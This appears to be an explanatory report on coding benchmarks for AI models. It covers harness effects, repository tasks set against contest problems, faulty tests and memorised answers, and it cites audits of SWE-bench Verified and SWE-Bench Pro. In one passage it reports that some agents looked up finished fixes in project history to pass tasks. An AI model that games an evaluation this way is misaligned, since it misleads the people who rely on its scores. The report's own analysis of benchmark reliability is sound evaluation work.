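| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve an issue, usually a small bug | 500 tasks, 12 Python projects | 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make a larger change to a detailed specification | 1,865 tasks, 41 projects | 80.3%, Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
| DeepSWE | Add a feature | 113 tasks, 91 projects | 79.0%, Muse Wonder (October 2026) |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program from its behaviour | 200 programs | None fully solved by nine models (May 2026) |
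| SWE-Marathon | Build a complete system over many hours | 20 tasks | Under 30% (June 2026) |

The ProgramBench result is older than the models that lead the rest of the table, so it may no longer describe what the best models can do. The strongest model evaluated, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. SWE-Marathon has so few tasks that each is worth five percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two models may come from just two tasks.

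Old scores can stay in circulation for a long time and lead readers to badly underestimate current models. The text on Scale AI's own page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, still gives top scores of around 23%, while the leaderboard below it lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5%.

A score also depends on the version of the benchmark. In October 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, replaced its benchmark with a harder one that has more varied tasks and stricter marking. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5% to 26.3%. Harder tasks can also separate models that looked almost equal on easier ones. Six leading models were within eight points of each other on the old version and are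 spread over nearly 22 on the new one.

FrontierCode awards each solution points for meeting criteria on a weighted list, but gives it zero if it fails any criterion that Cognition treats as essential. A score of 45.5% on FrontierCode is therefore not equivalent to 45.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, which is the share of tasks solved.

Some testers combine several benchmarks into one index, so an index score is not a pass rate on any one benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 70 and GPT-6 Astra 67 on a coding-agent index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives them 167 and 164 on Epoch AI's software-engineering index. Both indexes put the models in the same order, which is mildly reassuring, but a three-point lead on either scale is small.

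### A score belongs to a model and its harness

The harness can affect a score as much as a new generation of model does. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

The effect has persisted in newer models. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, gives results for OpenAI models in two harnesses: Terminus-2, which provides a plain command line and no special tools, and Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness.

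| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

GPT-5.4 leads the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini by 12 points in Terminus-2 but by only 4 in Codex, though the tasks and the models are the same. Someone deciding whether the larger model is worth its price could reach opposite conclusions from the two columns.

The choice of harness can change which company's model appears to lead. With the Terminus-2 harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, six points above OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But in the companies' own reports, GPT-5.4 led by four points, with 57.7% to Opus 4.6's 53.4%. Brand and Denain explain that developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others, so results in one often don't carry over to another. Using one simple harness for every model is consistent, but it can penalise a model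 whose developer trained it to work with richer tools.

Limits on turns and spending are also part of the setup. When Deng and colleagues allowed at most 50 turns (rounds of acting and seeing the result) and $2 per task, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public Pro tasks and GPT-5 solved 25.9%. Without those limits, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and GPT-5 solved 41.8%, so GPT-5's eight-point lead disappeared. Scale Labs lists runs capped at 50 turns and runs of up to 250 turns on the same leaderboard, and some entries use a different harness. A note on the page explains this, but someone who looks only at the ranking would miss it.

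Some systems also make several attempts at a task and submit the most promising one, which makes scores as hard to compare as extra attempts do on contest benchmarks. The SWE-bench team therefore keeps two rankings for Verified. The full leaderboard accepts any kind of system, while the "Bash Only" view ranks models that are all run in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent.

Scores vary between runs even when the model and harness are the same. Mehta and colleagues got 26.5% when they tested Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE in mini-SWE-agent, but the public leaderboard gave 31.0% for the same pairing, a difference of about five of the 113 tasks. Results for several models in the same harness, with the same limits and preferably several runs each, are much better evidence than figures from separate announcements.

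Some testers now name the harness along with the model, which is good practice. Artificial Analysis attributes its score of 67 to GPT-6 Astra in Codex and its score of 70 to Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) does the same for its test on private company code, on which Fable 5.1 in Claude Code solved 38.8%. In contrast, LLM Reference doesn't record a harness for the DeepSWE entry it ranks first, even though it warns on the same page that DeepSWE scores only make sense together with their harnesses.

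### The abilities behind one number

To resolve an issue, a model has to find the right place in the project, understand how the surrounding code works, make the edit, test it and submit it in the required format. The score shows only whether the whole process succeeded.

Jimenez and colleagues tested how much early models were held back by having to find the code that needed changing. Their search program missed every file that needed changing in almost half the tasks. Giving Claude 2 the correct files more than doubled its score, and showing it only the code near the required edits in those files raised the score further, to 5.9%. The model still failed about 94% of the tasks even then, so finding the code was only part of the difficulty.

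Models could also fail because of the form of their answers. With files from the search program, only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the project, and the rest scored zero even if the idea behind them was right. Modern harnesses let the model edit files directly, but the form of a submission can still matter. According to Harbor, which distributes DeepSWE, the marking software collects only the changes that the agent has committed, so an agent that finished the work but did not commit it would presumably score zero.

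By 2025, models with similar scores were failing in quite different ways. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and GPT-5 scored 25.9%. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed attempts by cause. Claude Opus 4.1 submitted a patch in 74% of its failures, and half of those patches ran but did the wrong thing. GPT-5 submitted nothing in 73% of its failures, almost always because it had misused its tools. These runs were limited to 50 turns and $2 per task, though, and GPT-5 scored much higher without those limits, which suggests that they caused some of its failures.

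Larger changes make the editing step harder. Deng and colleagues found that success was fairly steady on tasks confined to one file and dropped sharply as the number of files grew. A model's score on one-file fixes is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle a change that spans ten files.

Many recent attempts go wrong in how the model tests its work. In Mehta and colleagues' run on DeepSWE, the median failed attempt by Kimi K2.7 Code passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of failed attempts broke none of the existing behaviour covered by the tests. When they read the failures, they found that the model had often missed a requirement or tested only the cases its code already handled. It also sometimes broke behaviour it should have left alone, or relied on an assumption it never checked.

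Partial credit would give some sense of how close such attempts came, but it can overstate their progress. In *ProgramBench*, Yang and colleagues report both the share of tests passed and the share of programs fully solved, and they warn that the first is useful only for comparing models. A single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, so a program that passes 95% of its tests may be much less than 95% finished.

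## What working inside an existing project adds to the problem

The statement of a contest problem contains everything a model needs to solve it. In an existing project, much of that information is in the code, which the model has to find and understand before it can write anything useful.

### Counting the runs that sum to k

Given a list of 200,000 integers, some of them negative, and a target number k, how many stretches of neighbouring numbers add up to k? In the list 1, 2, −1, 1, 3 with k = 3, the answer is four: the first two numbers, the first four, the last three, and the final 3 alone.

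The obvious program adds up every run. A list of n numbers has n(n + 1)/2 runs, or about 20 billion here. Even at one addition per run, a fast program would need around ten seconds and a Python program many minutes. Contests typically allow a few seconds.

Running totals avoid this. Let P(j) be the sum of the first j numbers, with P(0) = 0. The run from position i + 1 to position j adds up to P(j) − P(i), so it equals k exactly when P(i) = P(j) − k. The program can therefore go through the list once, keep a table of how often each total has come up, and at every step look up the current total minus k:

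```python
def count_runs(numbers, k):
    seen = {0: 1}
    total = count = 0
    for x in numbers:
        total += x
        count += seen.get(total - k, 0)
        seen[total] = seen.get(total, 0) + 1
    return count
```

In the example, the totals are 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 and 6. When the program reaches 6, it looks up 3, finds that this total has come up twice, and counts two runs that end there.

Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the idea. A programmer who has it can write the code in a few minutes, but can still make mistakes. If the table doesn't start with an entry for zero, the program misses every matching run that begins at the first number. If the program records the current total before doing the lookup, it counts an empty run at every position when k = 0.

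### A trailing newline in Django

The other task is django-11099 from SWE-bench Verified, and its title is "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". Django checks usernames against a regular expression, a pattern that describes which texts are acceptable. This one allows letters, digits, underscores and the symbols . @ + and -. It ends in `$`, which most programmers read as "end of the text". In Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so a username with an invisible line break after it gets through. The code `\Z` matches only at the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the gold patch, which makes the same change in two places:

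```
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The model has to know or look up how `$` behaves and find the right file among the thousands in Django, but it doesn't have to devise an algorithm. It also has to notice that the file contains two validators that need the same fix, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets.

For this task, the person who reported the bug had already done most of that work by naming both validators, quoting the pattern and suggesting the new one. A single text search finds the file, and some models can also recite the fix from memory. Brand and Denain say that such suggestions are not uncommon in SWE-bench Verified and defend them as a normal feature of good bug reports, which seems fair. If the report had said only that two users seemed to have the same name, the model would have had to trace the symptom to the sign-up form and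 then to the validators, making the same two-line patch a much harder task. Patch size is therefore a poor guide to a task's difficulty, which depends heavily on how much the issue leaves out.

### Ability by ability

| | Contest problem | Task in an existing project |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Complete, with formats, ranges, limits and samples | An issue, often by a user, that may leave out details |
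| Code to read | None | From one file to many, in a project of up to hundreds of thousands of lines |
| Code to write | One program, usually of a few dozen lines | From two lines to several hundred, often across files |
| Hidden conventions | Almost none | Names, existing helper functions, error messages, style |
| Tools | Optional, though running the code helps | Search, editing, building the project, running its tests |
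| Length of work | One answer, or hours of repeated attempts | Usually dozens of steps, sometimes hours |
| What counts as correct | Right output for every hidden input, within the limits | The new behaviour works and the old behaviour survives; maintainers also have to want the change |

Tool use and length of work no longer separate contest problems from repository tasks very well, since OpenAI's system spent about three hours on a single problem at the 2026 AtCoder finals. The level of detail in the specification doesn't always separate them either. SWE-Bench Pro's written requirements make its tasks more like contest problems, and GPT-5 solved about three times as many tasks with them as without.

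The amount of code to write varies widely within both kinds of benchmark. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists average solutions of 21 lines for the APPS contest problems and 60 for CodeContests. In the same paper, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote whole Python projects from a description and design diagrams. They passed over 40% of the tests on projects of under 500 lines but under 15% on projects of more than 2,000. The models had no existing code to read, so size alone seems to make the work harder. Within repository-level benchmarks, the number of files to change matters too. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average task changes 1.3 files in SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 in SWE-Bench Pro.

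Hidden conventions are harder to count. In one Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. That is arguably a fault in the tests, but projects also have many legitimate conventions. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) describe one in *DevBench*, a set of 1,800 short completion tasks modelled on how developers use Microsoft's coding tools. The model has to write a method that resumes a paused subscription. The method must check that the subscription is paused and that a waiting period has passed, then make the change through an existing helper function, because that function also writes to the audit log. A method that changed the status directly would look right, but the change would not be logged.

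In DevBench the model can see everything it needs, and a task averages only 58 lines. Even so, the best of the nine models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, solved 43.5% of the tasks. So a model can miss a convention that it can see.

### The same model with and without the project

The most direct way to measure the effect of project context is to give a model the same task with and without code from other files. This is easy to do with line completion. *CARET* (2026) explains that in all 2,124 Python tasks in CrossCodeEval, the missing line depends on information from another file. Models that see only the current file do poorly on such tasks.

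Having the other files doesn't guarantee that a model uses them. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, give an example in which the missing line should place an order by calling `processPurchase`, which belongs to a class in another file. The model instead follows the current file and calls `processData`. They say that models still can't tell which kind of context a given line needs.

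Models have the same difficulty writing whole functions. *CoderEval* (2023) uses functions from Python and Java projects, some standalone and others dependent on code elsewhere in the project. The three models tested did substantially better on the standalone ones. Over 70% of functions in open-source projects are dependent, but HumanEval contains none of these. *DevEval* (2024) found an average of 3.22 dependencies per dependent function across 500 projects.

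Giving a model the missing code helps a lot. In *GraphCodeAgent* (2025), GPT-4o wrote functions from the description alone and then as part of an agent that retrieves code from the project. The agent's gain in pass@1 was:

- 58 points for functions that depend only on code in the same file
- 32 points for functions that depend on code in both the same file and others
- 25 points for functions that depend only on other files
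- 31 points for functions that depend on nothing else in the project

The surprising gain is on standalone functions. Project code may help by showing the model similar functions and the project's conventions. Some of the gain may also have come from the agent's other steps rather than the retrieved code.

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) found a much larger gap between models' results on invented code and on real code. It tested seven models, including GPT-5, on classes, which bundle data with the functions that work on it. On ClassEval, a benchmark of 100 classes that its makers wrote by hand, the models passed 84–89% of the tests. On 400 classes from real projects, they passed 25–34%, whether or not the classes had been public before the models' training data ended.

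In both cases the models saw only a skeleton of the class, with the names of its functions and any descriptions. On the real classes, most failures came from using something that an object doesn't have or passing the wrong type of value, as one would expect from a programmer guessing at code they can't see. But the gap was nearly as large for classes that depend on little else, so missing dependencies can't be the whole explanation. Rahman and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate weak implementation from missing project context, because every model lacked that context. The tests for the real classes, which an automatic tool generated, were also weaker. They exercised 59% of the code's branches, compared with 93% for ClassEval. The 25–34% range shows how models do when someone pastes a class outline into a chat window, and is weak evidence of how an agent that can open the project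 would do.

*ReCUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) removed one file from a project and gave the model the rest. It used 366 Python files from 20 projects created after January 2025. The model was still given the missing file's function names and any descriptions, but not the function bodies. More than half the files had no descriptions, so for those the model had to work out what each function should do from the code that calls it.

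GPT-5 rebuilt 37.6% of the files well enough to pass every test. It passed all the tests of a file's internal logic for 45.7% of files, and all the tests of how a file works with the rest of the project for 35.4%. All eight models had a gap of this kind, which averaged 9.6 points.

Another experiment in ReCUBE suggests that models often have the information they need but don't use it. GPT-5 Mini rebuilt 33.4% of the files with the whole project pasted into its input and 31.2% as an agent that explored the project by itself. When Hong and colleagues gave the agent tools for seeing which parts of the project call the missing code, it rebuilt 38.8%, slightly more than the larger GPT-5 did with the whole project in its input. But the projects are mostly tools for building AI applications, so the result may not hold for other kinds of software.

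### Finding the place is the smaller part

Experiments on issue resolution can separate finding the code from knowing what to do with it. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) took the 70 usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose gold patches change more than one file. He told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which files those patches change and had it answer without running any code. The model resolved 19 tasks when given the complete files, 25 when given only the pieces of code that needed editing, and 23 when given those pieces plus an outline of the rest of each file.

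These differences are too small to mean much, since repeating one run exactly changed the outcome on six of the 70 tasks. But even in its best run, the model failed almost two-thirds of the tasks, even though it was shown exactly which code to change. Multi-file tasks are harder than the rest of Verified, and the model would surely have done better if it could have run tests.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, compared five kinds of help. They ran an agent on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live (which keeps adding new issues) and parts of SWE-Bench Pro. In each run they gave it one piece of information taken from the reference solution or the tests:

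- the tests that reproduce the problem
- the chain of function calls that leads to the failure
- the definitions of the functions that the correct change uses
- the places to edit
- the existing tests that must still pass

Tests that reproduce the problem helped most on every benchmark. The places to edit ranked fourth on SWE-bench-Live and SWE-Bench Pro, ahead of only the existing tests, but second on Verified, perhaps because its patches are so small that knowing where to edit nearly reveals the fix.

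The result partly follows from the test setup, since the tests that reproduce the problem are also used for scoring, and an agent that has them can keep trying until it passes. Li, Jin and colleagues therefore had a stronger model work out the same five kinds of information and gave them to a weaker model. The order of usefulness was the same. So agents most lack a precise account of what the corrected program should do, which a contest problem always supplies.

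Descriptions of the project don't seem to fill the gap. Many teams now keep a file of notes on a project for coding agents to read. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that such files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of two leading agents on 17 real tasks. The failures came from poor implementation, not missing knowledge about the project. With only 17 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of several points. But Sam-Bodden found something similar on a smaller scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 of 45 questions about a piece of code's behavior when it could read the code, and only 4 when it had a summary instead.

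Familiarity with a project also saves an agent much of the reading. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports an experiment that changed how SWE-bench projects are presented but kept the underlying tasks the same. Three models, including GPT-5.1, then needed 33–112% more actions and took in at least twice as much text. On a company's private code, an agent would have to do that extra reading every time. *ContextBench* (2026) offers a way to measure this reading. Experts marked the code needed to solve each of 1,136 tasks, and testers can compare it with the code an agent opened.

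### How much of the gap remains

Most of the cleanest comparisons use models from 2023 to 2025, so they are better evidence of the effect of context than of the gap's current size. Hong and colleagues report that the best models have nearly closed the gap on line completion, and that such benchmarks have lost favour because scores are close to perfect. Small repairs in well-known Python projects are also close to solved.

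*SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests larger changes in a less familiar kind of software, with 417 tasks from 30 projects that run on graphics chips. More than half of the tasks require edits in at least two programming languages. Models were tested in two settings. In one, the model got the full text of the files that needed changing and had to answer in a single pass. In the other, it worked as an agent that had to find the files but could build and run the project.

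| Model | Given the files, single pass | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.5% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 12.9% | 33.0% |

Every model did better as an agent, even though it had to find the files itself. Exploring the project and running its code helped more than being told where to work. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from running code and how much from reading other files. GPT-6 Astra gained the least, possibly because stronger models make fewer mistakes that a test run would catch.

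Current models can largely write code that fits into a project. GPT-5.2's single-pass changes built without errors on only 48% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra's did on all of them. The remaining problem is code that builds but does the wrong thing. Tasks that change more files are also still harder, at least for the models whose results Chen, Liu and colleagues broke down by number of files. GPT-5.1-Codex as an agent resolved 37.5% of tasks that change one or two files and 21.4% of those that change five or more.

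### What both kinds of task share

Contest problems and repository tasks both require a model to work out what code will do when it runs. Tracing the code reveals the mistake in each worked example. The order of two lines in the counting function matters when k = 0, and the Django pattern accepts a name followed by a line break.

*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow a calculation through several files in real projects. The researchers took each project's own tests, hid the expected results and had models predict them. Given exactly the right files, the best of seven models, DeepSeek-R1, was right 69.1% of the time. All seven did worse when the researchers changed the inputs and outputs but kept the logic, so some of the correct predictions probably came from memory. In a related task, models had to list the files that a test uses. They rarely named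 a wrong file but missed many of the right ones. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

An agent that can run the code doesn't have to predict the result, but it still has to think of an input that would expose a mistake. Many failed attempts on DeepSWE lacked a test with such an input, and so do contest attempts that pass the sample inputs but fail a hidden one.

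## Checking a score for leaked answers and faulty tests

A model can pass a task it hasn't really solved, because it saw the answer in training or because the tests are too lenient. It can also fail a task it has solved, because the tests are too strict. The total score doesn't reveal how much these errors raised or lowered it, so people have to check the tasks one at a time. Several teams did so in 2026 and found serious problems in the two repository-level benchmarks that AI companies quoted most.

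### Why the two families fail differently

Programming contest organisers state exactly what a correct program must do and write tests to catch incorrect ones, so verdicts from the official tests are usually reliable. But after the contest, the problems, editorials and many accepted programs are online, where AI companies collect training data, so the answers may be in a model's training data.

Repository tasks use tests that a developer wrote to check one particular change. The tests may depend on names and messages that the developer happened to choose, so an equally good repair can fail them. They may also skip parts of the change that the developer saw no need to check.

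The answers to repository tasks are public too, and companies can hardly avoid them because they train on recent copies of popular projects, which already contain the repaired code. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found that The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, included over 85% of the source projects. More than half of the fixes were still in place in the projects' code.

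### Weak tests in contest benchmarks

LeetCode and Codeforces don't release their hidden tests, as *VeriContest* (2026) points out, and AtCoder stopped publishing tests for new contests in December 2024. Benchmark makers write their own tests instead, and these often accept wrong programs.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. At that rate, a model that scored 50% on the hard problems would have correctly solved about 30%. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that these tests miss.

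Adding more tests helps less than one might expect. Randomly generated tests resemble each other, so a mistake that survives the first few dozen will often survive the rest. Ma and colleagues express this with two quantities: p, the average chance that one test exposes a given mistake, and ρ, the average correlation between tests (how strongly they tend to catch or miss the same mistakes). A set of n tests is then worth only about

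n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tests, and the chance of catching the mistake is roughly 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff.

Suppose each test has a 10% chance of catching a mistake (p) and the correlation between tests (ρ) is 0.05. A hundred independent tests would almost certainly catch the mistake, but a hundred tests with this correlation are worth about 17 independent ones and catch it 83% of the time. A thousand catch it 87% of the time, and adding more can't raise the rate above 88%. Ma and colleagues saw the same levelling off when they ran generated tests against thousands of faulty programs that people had submitted to contest sites.

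A model also tends to overlook the same cases in the tests it writes directly as in its programs. On AtCoder problems with official tests, models' programs did much better on the tests the models had written than on the official ones.

Adding tests can also cause correct programs to fail. For CodeContests, Li and colleagues created extra tests by altering existing inputs. These tests, along with some filtering, cut their estimated rate of false positives (wrong programs that pass) from 62% to 4%. But *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that some of the altered inputs were malformed, and that other tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. Of 122 problems checked, 35 had correct solutions that failed the tests.

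The safest contest benchmarks either use the organisers' complete tests, as *OJBench* does, or have experienced competitors write new ones, as *AetherCode* did.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked any fault the engineers reported.

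In February 2026 OpenAI announced that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model:

- In 35.5% (49 tasks), the tests were too strict and demanded details of implementation that a correct solution doesn't need.
- In 18.8% (26 tasks), the tests checked features that the description never mentions.
- The remaining 5.1% (7 tasks) had other faults.

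One of the overly strict tasks is pylint-4551, whose tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never names. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user asked for these diagrams to reflect type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. If a model adds the feature without creating a function named `get_annotation`, the test file crashes on import and the model gets no credit.

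The developer's change in sympy-18199 fixed three separate problems with one mathematical function, and the tests check all three, but the task description mentions only one. OpenAI saw models fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and deliberately chose ones that o3 tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks it found are 16.4% of the 500, and that is a minimum, because some of the 362 unaudited tasks may have tests that are too lenient.

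A model that solved every other task and none of those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was just below that. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, or about 478 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. Either many of the faulty tasks were hard but possible, or the model had information missing from the task descriptions.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to look for faults in 5,041 tasks from 24 coding benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault in 14.1% of the tasks and a minor one in another 14.2%. It also flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without access to OpenAI's post. These percentages are rough. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of the 21 faults for which the maintainers had independently proposed repairs.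 Only 58% of its findings there clearly matched one of those repairs, though some of the rest were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

### How much of a score is memory

OpenAI first saw signs of leaked answers in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, the model wrote that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

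OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks, and in some cases the whole fix. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for that and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

One of these examples is django-11451, in which Django's login code queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. GPT-5.2 received the task's number and a fragment of its title. It named the right file and function and wrote the two new lines, which start with the condition `if username is None or password is None`. A good programmer could have guessed the check on the username, but the hint didn't mention the password, so the second half of the condition suggests that the model had memorized the fix.

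A model that can recite a fix when someone asks for it doesn't necessarily use that memory when it works on the task. The experiment in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* that made models take many more steps tests this more directly. To disguise the projects, the researchers renamed files and functions, reordered code, rewrote the parts near the bug without changing their behaviour, and reworded the issue. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

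| Model | Original project | Disguised project |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, scored 14.4 points lower, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, and rewording the issue made almost no difference.

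To check whether the disguise made the tasks harder, the researchers also disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. With so few solved tasks, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but a fall as large as the one on Verified would probably have shown up.

The disguise removes some legitimate knowledge, because a model that knows Django well is more useful to people who work on Django. But for a company with private code, the disguised score is the better guide.

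Wu and colleagues instead estimated the effect by discarding tasks. They checked whether a model had trained on a project by asking it to complete rare snippets that occur several times in that project's code, then checked whether the fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended. If so, they counted the task as leaked.

This filtering was applied to the ten best systems on the Verified leaderboard as of October 2025. For most of them, it left only 174 of the 500 tasks, and their scores on these were 5–12% lower than their original scores, in relative terms. On tasks that reviewers had expected to take one to four hours, the relative drop was 20–29%, but there were only 42 such tasks before filtering. The top system went from solving 19 of 42 to solving 9 of 25, and solving three more of the 25 would have erased the difference.

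The effect seems to have shrunk over time. Wu and colleagues found a relative drop of 42.5% for models from 2023 and 5.2% for models from 2025. The 2023 figure is less certain because those models solved few of the tasks, but a shrinking effect is plausible, since a model that can work out a fix relies less on having memorized it. The method leaves the projects recognizable, which may be why the drops are smaller than some of those on disguised projects.

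The issue can also contain the answer, as with Django's username validators. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) found 37 tasks in Verified where the issue or the discussion below it contained the solution.

### SWE-Bench Pro and Scale AI's reply

In July 2026 OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%).

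Some tests were too strict, some enforced requirements that the instructions left out, and others were so lenient that incomplete work passed. In a few tasks, the instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) describes one such task from Open Library, in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

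The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to explain if so many tasks are broken. At 80.3%, the model passed 587 tasks and failed 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, it passed at least 200 − 144 = 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 249 − 144 = 105 by the engineers' count. The true number is probably higher, since the model surely failed some sound tasks too.

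Lenient tests explain part of this, because they make a task easier to pass. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) according to the agents and about 69 (9.4%) according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. It may have guessed what the developers wanted from the surrounding code, or remembered it. In February, OpenAI had found some leakage in Pro, though much less than in Verified, and no complete fix recited word for word.

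Some agents also found the finished fix in a project's history. According to The Decoder, this led Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) mentions another team's repaired version of the benchmark that blocked access to such answers. On that version, one model failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed.

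When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index, the order of the leading systems changed. GPT-5.5 in Codex, which had scored only 31 on Pro, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published in October 2026, is in effect Scale AI's reply, written with researchers at the AI company Reflection AI. The team largely accepted the criticism. It discarded 89 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642, and repaired 391 of those. The changes affected 480 tasks, or 66% of the original benchmark, but not all of these were necessarily unfair. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that run the grading, for example to stop them running the whole project's tests.

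Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the review. When a task's instructions left something out, an engineer added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, then had to pass the hidden tests using only the new instructions. In one task, from the security scanner Vuls, the program has to list the applications on a Mac. Agents that followed the original instructions reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No system had solved this task in the team's earlier runs, but all five systems tested solved it once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending.

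The engineers also found that 45 of the 200 tasks that the team's own automatic audits had flagged didn't have the alleged fault. (OpenAI's agents also flagged 200 tasks, but by a different method.) Some of the tasks that OpenAI counted as broken may have been fine too, which would lower the minimum of 56.

On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of the tasks and fails four, so faulty tasks probably caused many of the best models' remaining failures on the original. But the repairs also made some tasks easier, because agents no longer have to infer certain requirements. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that they can block agents from looking up a fix but can't stop models from recalling one they memorised, and all the fixes are older than the models they tested. Because even the weakest of their eleven systems solves 87.2% of the tasks, they also selected 51 harder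 ones, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

### Fresh problems

The obvious way to avoid leaked answers is to use problems that are newer than the model's training data. Models often do much worse on these:

| Model and task | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, programming problems in Java | 52.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o, programming problems in Scala | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), issue resolution | 35.2% | 21.9% |
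| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), issue resolution | 39.7% | 21.3% |
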